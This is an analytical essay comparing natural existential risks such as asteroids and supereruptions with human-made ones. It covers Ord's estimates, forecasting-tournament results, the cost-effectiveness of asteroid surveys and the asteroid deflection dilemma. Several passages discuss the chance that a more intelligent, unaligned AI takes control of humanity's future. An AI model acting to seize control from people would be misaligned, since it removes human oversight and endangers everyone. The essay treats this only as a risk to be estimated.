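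This is a good objection to treating Ord's figures as precise, but it doesn't show that they are too low. Modern conditions also protect us. Trade lets a region with a failed harvest buy food from one with a good harvest, as long as governments don't block exports. Our large population helps too, because a disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about 8 million people, probably more than were alive at any time before farming.

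Modern life has probably made extinction from natural causes less likely overall, though disease may be an exception. But it may well have made a collapse more likely, because billions of people now depend on power, transport and farming that a natural disaster could interrupt.

### Comparing recent assessments

Willis and colleagues compared impacts and supereruptions with nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI. They expect the risk from impacts and eruptions to stay the same or fall over the next decade, while human activity seems to be increasing the other risks, though they are too unsure about AI to say how much its risk is growing. Like Ord, they separate natural pandemics from asteroids and volcanoes. They group all pandemics with nuclear war and climate change, as long-standing dangers that are now changing. They find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more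 common, but think medical progress could make them less severe.

Willis and colleagues also agree with Ord that volcanoes are a bigger concern than asteroids. They estimate that supereruptions occur about every 15,000 years and impacts by asteroids about 3 km wide about every 10 million years, which makes supereruptions nearly 700 times as frequent. The difference for the next century is larger still, because the asteroid figure is a long-run average. Astronomers might also be able to deflect an asteroid, but Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption.

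Unlike Ord, they don't estimate the chance that each hazard will end humanity. That caution is reasonable for eruptions. Researchers broadly agree that natural causes are very unlikely to kill everyone in the next century, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could. They know much less about whether civilisation would collapse after a supereruption, and whether the survivors would ever rebuild it.

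The existential risk from eruptions depends heavily on these two unknowns. If the chance of a supereruption is 1 in 170 per century, one in ten would cause a worldwide collapse, and one in ten collapses would be permanent, the existential risk is 1 in 17,000 per century, close to Ord's figure. If the last two chances were each one in two, the risk would be about 1 in 680, fifteen times Ord's figure. That seems too pessimistic, since it assumes that half of all collapses would be permanent even though survivors would still have tools, books and farmland, but our species' survival so far can't rule it out.

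## From low natural risk to the claim that human-made risk dominates

Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 for the next hundred years. For all causes together, natural and human-made, his estimate is 1 in 6. If both figures are right, human activity accounts for more than 99.9% of existential risk. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The existential risk from natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 in the next century.
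2. The existential risk from human activity is far higher than that.
3. So human activity accounts for nearly all existential risk.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the first, that natural risk is low, doesn't support the second, that human-made risk is high. Similarly, a country with few deaths from snakebite doesn't necessarily have dangerous roads. If human-made risk were only 1 in a million, natural risk would make up 99% of the total. Both risks could be small, though it is easy to slide from thinking that nature probably won't kill us to thinking that we probably will.

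The asteroid surveys and the fossil record show only that natural risk is low, so even a small human-made risk could exceed it. Whether human-made risk is in fact larger depends on separate evidence about nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI.

### Ord's figures for human-made risks

Wiblin and colleagues and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* give Ord's estimates for the next century:

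| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes, including natural ones | 1 in 6 |

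The separate figures add up to about 19%, but that total double-counts cases in which more than one risk would strike. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 10 figure for AI is the product of two guesses. He put the chance that someone will create something more intelligent than humanity within a century at about 50%, and the chance that we would then lose control of our future at 20%. He argued that humans, not orangutans, decide what happens to the Earth because we are intelligent and can learn from each other and work together, and that a more intelligent AI would take that advantage away. It isn't clear whether the figure covers only AI systems that seize power for themselves, or also people who use AI to seize it.

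Engineered pandemics differ from natural ones mainly in intent, since natural germs evolve to spread rather than to kill, whereas a weapons designer can make killing the goal. Ord therefore puts the engineered risk more than 300 times higher than the natural one. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, he mentions that the Soviet Union reportedly made 20 tons of smallpox. He also worries about how fast new methods spread, noting that university students were repeating two major breakthroughs in genetic engineering within two years. This is good evidence that some people have wanted terrible biological weapons and that more people will be able to try making them, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make a disease that kills nearly everybody.

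Ord finds it hard to describe exactly how nuclear war or climate change would end humanity, and the scientists who study nuclear winter don't think extinction is likely. His figures come from doubt, because either event would change the world so much and so quickly that he can't be more than 99% sure we would recover. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of an all-out nuclear war and a 1 in 100 chance of never recovering from it would together give a risk of 1 in 1,000.

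Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already assumes that people will recognize these dangers and act on them. If we mostly keep ignoring them, his estimate is 1 in 3.

In February 2024, Ord reassessed the four best-known risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought that climate risk had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen, and that some changes in pandemics and AI had raised the risk while others had lowered it. None of his estimates had changed much. War in Ukraine had raised nuclear tensions, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. The newest AI systems had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about ethics, but the world's largest companies were now racing to build them.

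His account of the climate resembles the asteroid story. Humanity has emitted less than it otherwise would have, which reduced the danger. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the world warms if carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C to one of 2.5 to 4°C. Like cataloguing asteroids, this made the worst outcomes less probable on the evidence we have without changing the hazard itself.

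### How far the estimates could fall

Ord's figure for AI is 1,000 times his figure for all natural causes, which is 1 in 10,000. For the AI figure to be that low with the same 50% chance of superhuman AI, the chance of losing control would have to be 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 5.

Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI estimate is three times too high and his natural estimate three times too low, the AI risk is 1 in 30 and the natural risk about 1 in 3,300, so the AI risk is still about 110 times as high. If we instead keep his original AI estimate and replace his natural one with the upper limit of 1 in 870 inferred from our species' survival, the AI risk is 87 times as high.

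The claim that human-made risk dominates doesn't depend on Ord's estimate for AI. Without AI, his other figures for human-made risk still add up to about 9%, roughly 900 times the natural total. If we also drop engineered pandemics and the two vague categories, the three remaining risks add up to 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the natural total. The further claim that AI is the largest risk does depend on the AI estimate.

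Still, some people who have studied the question put the risk from AI below Ord's total for natural risks. The lowest estimate in Hadshar's comparison of forecasts is Fodor's, at 0.0005% by 2120, or 1 in 200,000. That is a twentieth of Ord's total.

*Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that Ord's risk estimates for AI and pandemics are too high, and explains why their size matters even if both dangers deserve more attention than they get. Ord's book claims that we are living through a period of exceptional danger that can't last long. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so the danger would have to end soon, either because we reduced it or because we didn't survive. At 1 in 1,000 per century, which is still ten times the natural risk, the chance would be 99%, and we could live with the danger for a very long time.

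### How much the asteroid surveys matter to the total

We can work out the totals without the telescope surveys to test how much the conclusion depends on them. We assume, as Ord's figures imply, that about one in nine impacts by an object wider than 1 km would cause an existential catastrophe. The table adds the risk from impacts to Ord's 1 in 10,000 risk from eruptions and compares the total with a human-made risk of 1 in 6.

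| | Without the surveys | With the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from impacts, next century | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Risk from impacts and eruptions together | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Human-made share of all existential risk | 99.93% | 99.94% |

The surveys cut the impact risk by a factor of about 18 and the natural total by about 15%, but they barely change the human-made share of the risk. Even if all of these impacts permanently ended civilisation and astronomers had never found an asteroid, the human-made share would still be above 99.8%.

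The surveys did even less to reduce the risk of extinction, because impacts large enough to threaten it were already so rare. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid wider than 10 km hits Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ruling out such an impact lowers a total extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 by less than 1%. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, which could cause a global catastrophe, the surveys lowered the chance of an impact from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000. In absolute terms, that reduction is about 240 times as large as the one from ruling out an impact by a larger asteroid.

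The asteroid surveys mattered more for ruling out high estimates of the risk. At the Snowmass workshop in 1981, scientists thought the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation could conceivably be as high as 1 in 30 per century, the same as Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. If that had been correct, and if civilisation had little chance of recovering, asteroids would be near the top of his table. Nobody can take that possibility seriously now that astronomers have counted the large asteroids.

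The best evidence that natural risk as a whole is low is our species' long survival and how long other mammal species have lasted. That premise would be well supported even without the asteroid surveys, so the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about human-made risk.

### What 169 forecasters thought

Ord's numbers are one philosopher's judgment. To find out what other people thought, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting things like elections and gold prices a year or two ahead. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters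 answered the main AI questions.)

The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. At each stage they could change their forecasts, and they had to explain them.

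Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the winner, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. This encourages participants to think carefully about other views, but they can be rewarded for predicting the group's forecasts correctly even if those forecasts are wrong.

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

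| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

Specialists in AI and nuclear war rated the risks in their own fields seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figure for natural causes. Karger takes this to mean that experts aren't simply more alarmed about everything. People agree more when they have a historical record to work from, and they have one for asteroids but not for AI.

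Both groups support the second premise. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at about 90 times the natural risk, and the experts at about 750 times. Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree that nuclear war is ten or twenty times as dangerous as natural causes, but Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters only five times. Hadshar is therefore only partly right that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural causes.

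The superforecasters and Ord disagree even more about engineered pathogens. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of such pathogens causing extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, over 300 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Ord's figure covers twenty more years and includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, but these differences can hardly explain the gap.

Human-made risk is also less dominant for global catastrophes than for extinction. The tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at about 9% from all causes, including 4% from nuclear war, 2% from AI, 1% from natural pathogens and 0.8% from engineered ones. Natural pathogens alone make up more than a tenth of that total, but only about a five-hundredth of the superforecasters' total for extinction.

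### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters agreed about natural risk, but individuals within the groups disagreed widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives the spread of individual answers as yearly risks. Over the whole period to 2100, and leaving out answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts run from about 1 in 7 million to 1% for natural causes, and from about 1 in a million to 37% for AI.

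The wording of the questions may have mattered too. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader points out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99 and may pick a number in that range without thinking, while odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this. The AI figure would have to fall by a factor of only 88 to match the superforecasters' figure for natural causes. But a habit of giving high percentages would inflate the natural figures as well, so the ratio between the two might not change much.

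The experts weren't a typical sample either. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which Ord is a leading figure, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end, and people who already worry about extinction are probably more willing to spend months discussing it.

Months of discussion hardly changed any participant's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if the participants were patiently weighing evidence. It is easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when events won't prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

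The institute then brought AI sceptics together with people concerned about AI to find the source of their disagreement. The two groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 differed by about 25 percentage points. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but even the best of these would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. Yet both groups thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important work by 2100.

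Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe disaster, such as the loss of half the population, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. Even for the period to 2100, the sceptics put the risk at about 0.1%, ten times Ord's figure for all natural causes.

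### What has happened since

The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

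There is little evidence that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly. Predicting how fast AI will improve is also different from predicting whether it will kill everyone.

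Faster progress matters because the superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they doubted when advanced AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% were told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Their estimate rose to 1% for extinction by 2100 and to 3% for extinction by 2200. The experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. For anyone who now expects such AI well before 2070, the higher figures are the better starting point, and they widen the gap between the risk from AI and the risk from natural causes.

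*Is it so much to ask*, a post about the lack of reliable forecasts, cites another attempt to pool opinions, a 2023 survey of AI experts. They gave a higher probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment because humans fail to control AI than to the same outcomes from AI for any reason. These estimates are inconsistent, since the first is one way for the second to happen. The post's author, who distrusts all the pooled forecasts, puts the risk from AI at 50% by 2100.

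### Measured frequencies and personal judgments

All these comparisons set a number that scientists have partly measured against numbers that people have made up. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, explains that we can work out the chance of an impact from how often asteroids have hit the Moon, much as we can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained after a forecast of rain. But human extinction can happen only once, and nobody has a set of similar planets to count. Stern accepts that Ord's numbers show which dangers Ord considers greater, but sees no way to tell whether the numbers are right. Stern would put the risk from AI much lower than Ord does.

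The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), which finds very little evidence for Ord's pandemic figures of 1 in 10,000 for natural ones and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Civilisation has survived terrible plagues. Ord also describes weak oversight of laboratories and an underfunded treaty against biological weapons, but while these could make a risk worse, they don't show how large it is. In Thorstad's view, a claim as extraordinary as a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe needs much stronger evidence, particularly when experts are sceptical. One reader objected that Thorstad had cited only a handful of researchers to show that most experts are sceptical. The objection is reasonable, but it isn't evidence for Ord's figures.

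Ord doesn't really dispute that the figures are subjective. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his chapters wouldn't compel a reader to accept his figures, and that he gave numbers because a word like "serious" could mean anything from one in a million to one in ten.

Estimates of natural risk also rely partly on guesses. Astronomers can measure how often large asteroids arrive, but the chance that civilisation would never recover from an impact is a guess, as it is for a nuclear war. But however pessimistic we are about recovery, the existential risk from objects wider than 1 km can't exceed the measured chance of one hitting us in the next century, which is 1 in 110,000. For AI, both of Ord's numbers are guesses, so no measurement rules out the result being a thousand times too high or several times too low.

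There is also reason to expect the highest figure in a list like Ord's to be too high. If someone estimates many risks and each estimate contains a large error, the highest estimate probably errs upward. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The title of a June 2026 post applying the idea to existential risk raises the possibility that the top estimates are 50,000 times too high. An error that large would put Ord's figure for AI at 1 in 500,000, well below the natural total. The curse is strongest when the estimates are little more than noise, so it is a better reason to doubt that the risk from AI is exactly 1 in 10 than to think AI is safer than volcanoes.

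### What uncertainty does to the estimate

People who defend high estimates reply that ignorance about a new danger is a reason for concern. If you are 99% sure that AI poses practically no existential risk, but think there is a 1% chance that Ord is right and the risk is 1 in 10, your overall estimate should be 1% of 1 in 10. That is 1 in 1,000, ten times the natural total. To get down to 1 in 10,000, you would have to be 99.9% sure that Ord is wrong. Very few people have evidence that strong about a technology that is still changing.

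The same reasoning raises estimates of natural risk much less, because humanity's long survival rules out the highest ones. We have no such record of surviving advanced AI or engineered pathogens.

However, the tournament's data show how this reasoning can go wrong. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the average forecast for natural extinction was 0.0084% per year, or about 1 in 12,000, which is 131 times the median. At that rate, our species would have had only about a 1 in 20 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The average was so high because a few people gave very high answers. The average for AI is nine times the median, and we have no survival record to show whether the high answers are just as wrong.

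Uncertainty alone also can't justify treating something as a grave threat to humanity, or every new invention would count as one. If somebody claims that a new kind of battery has a 1 in 10 chance of ending the world, the claim deserves less than a 1% chance of being right. AI differs because there is a plausible way for it to be dangerous, and because many people who have studied it, including some of the sceptics, take the danger seriously. Those are reasons to give high estimates some weight, but they come from argument and opinion, so we can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 500.

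Thorstad's demand for evidence therefore mainly weakens the exact figures and Ord's ranking of engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. It weakens the second premise less, because that premise only requires the total human-made risk to be higher than about 1 in 10,000. Rejecting it means believing that nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI and everything else people might invent in the next hundred years together pose no more risk than that. Weak evidence that the risk is high isn't enough to justify so much confidence that it is low.

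## How far the asteroid result changed research and funding priorities

Some of the people who study existential risk had been ranking AI above asteroids for nearly a decade by 2011, when NASA announced that it had met the Spaceguard goal for finding large asteroids. They therefore did not wait for that search to succeed before turning to AI.

### Early rankings

In 1996, when astronomers knew of only about a tenth of the large asteroids, the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book about how humanity might die out. According to Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), Leslie lists nuclear war first among the risks that people already recognise, and puts asteroids and computers among those they often overlook. The list isn't in order of probability. But in an essay about the book, *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) gives asteroids part of one sentence,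 among "more exotic dangers", and computers a whole paragraph. Computers helped to control nuclear weapons, and many AI researchers expected computers to overtake humans within a century. Several thought it might be good if computers then replaced us all.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters that might wipe out intelligent life on Earth, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Asteroids and comets came tenth, just below natural disease. Bostrom offered the list as a starting point for discussion. He used the long-run average of one impact by an object wider than 1 km every 500,000 years rather than the surveys, because he believed that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous objects. He thought that only a larger object, probably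 3 to 10 km wide, could kill everyone. He left very large volcanic eruptions off the list because he considered them too unlikely to end humanity. Ord later rated the risk from such eruptions a hundred times higher than the risk from asteroids. Opinions about natural risks have therefore changed a good deal, but none of these risks is rated close to AI.

The next year Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003), a book on threats to civilisation. Its chapter "Baseline natural hazards: asteroid impacts" treats impacts as a danger that people have always lived with. Rees was more concerned about new technology. Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?* names engineered germs, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers as his main subjects, and The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* reports that biological accidents and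 attacks alarmed him most. In Vision's interview *Our Fragile Future*, Rees gave a 50% chance that within a century civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a nuclear war, but thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

Ten years later, Rees said in the New Statesman that the yearly risk from asteroids is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals. That is true of the long-run average, but his point doesn't depend on astronomers having found any asteroids.

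In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks guessed how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity by 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports median answers of 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. Asteroids were not on the form, and participants mentioned them only when invited to add risks of their own.

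This is good evidence of when the ranking formed, but it does little to show that the ranking was right. The survey was informal and left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The sources are also not independent, since Bostrom wrote the 2002 list and helped to run the 2008 survey. But even some asteroid researchers doubted the priority of their own subject. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) asked what effort anyone had made to show that impacts were the most dangerous of the improbable disasters. The alternatives they listed included an airborne form of AIDS, agents developed for germ warfare and unexpectedly fast global warming, but not AI.

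In 2015, Ord argued that human-made causes pose at least ten times as much extinction risk as natural ones, using the fossil record as his evidence for natural risk. The telescope surveys therefore supported a ranking that people had already reached on other grounds. Finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth could have overturned that ranking, but otherwise the surveys had little influence on how AI ranked.

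### Asteroids as a worked example

Asteroids also stayed useful to the field because showing that humanity can reduce an existential risk requires a danger with a measurable probability, a remedy and a price, and asteroids have all three. Newberry uses them to answer people who doubt that anything we do today can predictably affect the distant future.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used asteroids to show that preventing a very unlikely disaster can still be good value. He assumed a 1 in a million chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity within a century, and a $20 billion programme of detection and deflection that would halve it. If humanity could otherwise expect to last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, the future holds 16 million billion years of human life. The expected gain is

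16 million billion × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 8 billion years of life

which works out at $2.50 per year of life.

Nearly all of that value belongs to people who haven't been born. If we count only the next thousand years, the cost rises to $4,000 per year of life. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and suppose they have 40 years left on average, it rises to $125,000. Governments often value a year of life at more than $100,000, so by that last estimate the programme would be a borderline case.

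The assumed cost was about right. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* quotes a 2010 estimate that tracking 90% of asteroids at least 140 m wide, and testing a way to deflect one, would cost $250 million a year. The planners expected to need that much for less than a decade, but even a full century of spending at that rate would total $25 billion. The 1-in-a-million risk is harder to defend today. It is close to the long-run chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than 10 km, but surveys have since lowered the estimate for the coming century to about 1 in 150 million. With the new figure and everything else unchanged, the cost per year of life rises from $2.50 to $375.

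Other researchers later made similar calculations for climate change and pandemics. The argument for putting extinction first depends on the assumption that only extinction has permanent effects, because populations recover from disasters that leave survivors. Alexandrie and Eden question this assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* Suppose a disaster halves the population and it never grows back. Every later generation is then half the size it would have been, so half as many future lives are lost as in an extinction. If such disasters are much more likely than extinction, preventing them could be the better investment.

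### What the search was worth

Newberry applied the method to the search that astronomers actually carried out. The cost per life saved is

cost ÷ (P × D × A)

where P is the chance of an impact in the next century as it looked before the search, D is the expected number of deaths, and A is the chance that advance warning would prevent them.

| | Asteroids 1 to 10 km wide | Asteroids over 10 km wide |
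|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $600 million | $600 million |
| P | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| D | 1.9 billion | 1 trillion |
| A | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Cost per life saved | $31,600 | $18,000 |

The 1.9 billion deaths are a quarter of the world's population, the share that the Spaceguard group assumed in 1992. The trillion includes future people. Newberry assumes that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives and stays on Earth, and that an impact by an asteroid this large has at least a 1% chance of ending that future. If humanity instead spread through the solar system, each dollar would save about 500 million lives by the same calculation. Such a result depends almost entirely on the guess about how many people will live in the future.

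The result also depends heavily on two other inputs. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder, because nobody has ever prevented an impact. Matheny assumed that a programme would be 50% effective, which lowers the first result to about $3,200 per life. The $600 million is an estimate of all spending up to about 2020. A 2013 estimate was only about $70 million, and by then astronomers had found more than 90% of the large asteroids. With the lower cost and the 1 in 20, the result is about $3,700 per life, though Newberry warns that the $70 million may leave some costs out.

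Newberry then estimates the cost per life saved of spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids, at $75,000 for those 1 to 10 km wide and just under $1,800 for larger ones. Unlike the calculation for the past search, both estimates leave out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would help. The estimate for larger asteroids also assumes that any impact by a 10 km asteroid would cause extinction, where the earlier calculation used a 1% chance. The table restores the missing factors.

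| | Past search | Remaining asteroids, Newberry's figure | Remaining asteroids, same assumptions as past search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km | $31,600 per life | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Over 10 km | $18,000 per life | $1,800 | $3.6 million |

Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors. Its original figures rest on inconsistent assumptions, which make finding the last of the very large asteroids look ten times better value than the whole search so far. With consistent assumptions, it is 200 times worse value, because it costs twice as much and removes a hundredth as much risk.

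According to Newberry, US government programmes value a life at around $9 million, while the most effective charities can save one for about $3,500. Given the corrected figures, finding the remaining large asteroids is still a sensible use of public money, but a donor can save far more lives by giving elsewhere.

### Why private funders left asteroids to governments

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety, looked into asteroids early on in *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), a brief review to help the foundation decide what to study further. The review lists several reasons to work on asteroids: a catastrophe could be enormous, scientists can measure the risk unusually well, and engineers already have designs for deflecting an asteroid.

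But there was little risk left to remove. The review cites a 2010 estimate that undiscovered asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year, and a later estimate of 64, projected to fall to 33 by 2030. The main opportunity for donors was Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope that a private group, the B612 Foundation, hoped to launch. Even if Sentinel had prevented all 91 deaths every year for a century, far more than any telescope could do alone, it would have cost about $49,000 per life saved.

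NASA was also already spending about $20 million a year on the search, less than half of the $50 million it needed to find 90% of asteroids in the 140 m class by 2030. A donor could have filled that gap, but members of Congress from both parties were calling for more action, so private money might only have paid for something taxpayers would have funded anyway. That is roughly what happened, as the private Sentinel telescope never flew and NASA is now building NEO Surveyor to do much the same job.

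The careers charity 80,000 Hours compares problems in a similar way, by asking how large they are, how easy they are to solve and how few people are working on them. Asteroids do well only on ease of solution, and a problem's size can outweigh that. Matheny's $20 billion programme lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million. With Ord's estimate that AI poses a 1 in 10 risk, spending the same money on AI safety would do as much good if it cut that risk by one part in 200,000. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would have to cut the risk by about one part in 7,600. Both reductions are small, but nobody can show that a given AI safety project would achieve them. The results of an asteroid search are easier to measure, because researchers can count the asteroids they find.

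Governments didn't follow the philosophers' ranking. Newberry cites a 2019 article by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which reported that NASA's planetary-defence budget had grown by more than 4,000% in ten years, to about $150 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours, spending on reducing the worst risks from AI was around $50 million in 2020. Planetary defence was therefore getting about three times as much money as AI safety in the year Ord's book rated AI 100,000 times as likely as asteroids to cause an existential catastrophe. The comparison would be harder to make today because AI companies now do much of the safety research themselves, and it overlaps with ordinary product development.

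Public spending on asteroids rose steeply after astronomers had found most of the large ones. This makes sense if the aim is to protect cities. Rees ranks asteroids well below new technology as a threat, but he helped write a declaration calling for astronomers to find them a hundred times faster (Boslough 2016).

Rees has also said that it would be worth spending $1 billion a year to reduce the asteroid risk. Boslough (2019) explains the reasoning, which is similar to how an insurer sets a premium. If an impact every 4 million years kills a billion people, each life is worth $3 million, and the recovery costs ten years of the world's economic output, the loss is about $4,000 trillion, or $1 billion a year when spread over the 4 million years. This premium is based on the long-run average risk, but surveys have removed about 95% of that risk for the coming century, so the premium for the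 rest is nearer $50 million a year. Any spending above that has to be justified by the protection it gives people from smaller asteroids.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro had a more basic objection to planetary defence. They supported the search for asteroids, which they considered cheap and useful, but feared that the means of pushing an asteroid away from the Earth would also let somebody push one towards it, a problem now called the deflection dilemma.

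They argued that a civilisation-threatening impact occurs naturally once in a few hundred thousand years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. If deflection technology is more likely than that to cause such an impact, through malice or error, developing it early makes us less safe. The best method they could foresee was a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid, each nudging it a little. They calculated that in 2070 about 60 megatons would be enough to steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth. They wrote that no other known method would let a small number of nuclear weapons destroy civilisation.

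A catalogue of asteroids makes it easier for an attacker to redirect one toward Earth. Astronomers knew of about 100 large asteroids in 1994, and Sagan and Ostro expected one of these per century to pass close enough to be redirected. If astronomers had catalogued all of the 2,000 they then thought existed, an attacker might have had to wait only about five years. The true number is closer to 940, which makes the wait about eleven years.

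They advised searching for asteroids now and building deflection technology later. A survey would probably give decades of warning, and the technology should be cheaper and safer by then. If no asteroid is on its way, waiting does no harm. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly thinks that humans are extremely unlikely to cause an impact, deliberately or by accident, but that this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact. Partly for this reason, Newberry says little about deflection, citing the danger of spreading harmful information.

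The surveys have strengthened the argument. The chance of a natural impact by a large asteroid in the next century is now about 1 in 120,000, so misuse would be the greater danger even at a much lower probability than before.

Supporters of deflection research reply that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It takes years to arrive, astronomers worldwide can watch it coming, and other countries might deflect it. Any state that could redirect an asteroid would already have missiles that reach their targets in half an hour. Attack is also harder than defence. To turn a direct hit into a miss, a defender has to shift the asteroid by about the Earth's radius, 6,400 km. An attacker who starts with an asteroid that would pass a million kilometres away has to shift it more than 150 times as far and also has to aim it.

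These replies are convincing if the attacker is a government that wants to win a war, but less so if it is somebody who wants to kill indiscriminately and doesn't mind waiting. Sagan and Ostro had such a person in mind, and gave the example of Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. They also doubted that anybody would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million km away, especially on the far side of an asteroid. Still, a single madman would have to stick to the plan for years and overcome the objections of many engineers.

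Deflection technology could also be misused without causing an impact. In a 2019 paper on nuclear deflection, Seth Baum weighed the protection it offers against its effect on the risk of war, since keeping nuclear explosives for asteroids might weaken disarmament efforts. He couldn't determine whether the overall risk would rise or fall. In *The Real Deflection Dilemma* (2004), the former astronaut Russell Schweickart pointed out that a slow push moves the expected point of impact gradually across the Earth's surface, so if the push stops halfway, the asteroid hits a country that was not originally in danger. Governments would have to agree in advance who should bear that risk.

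### What DART tested

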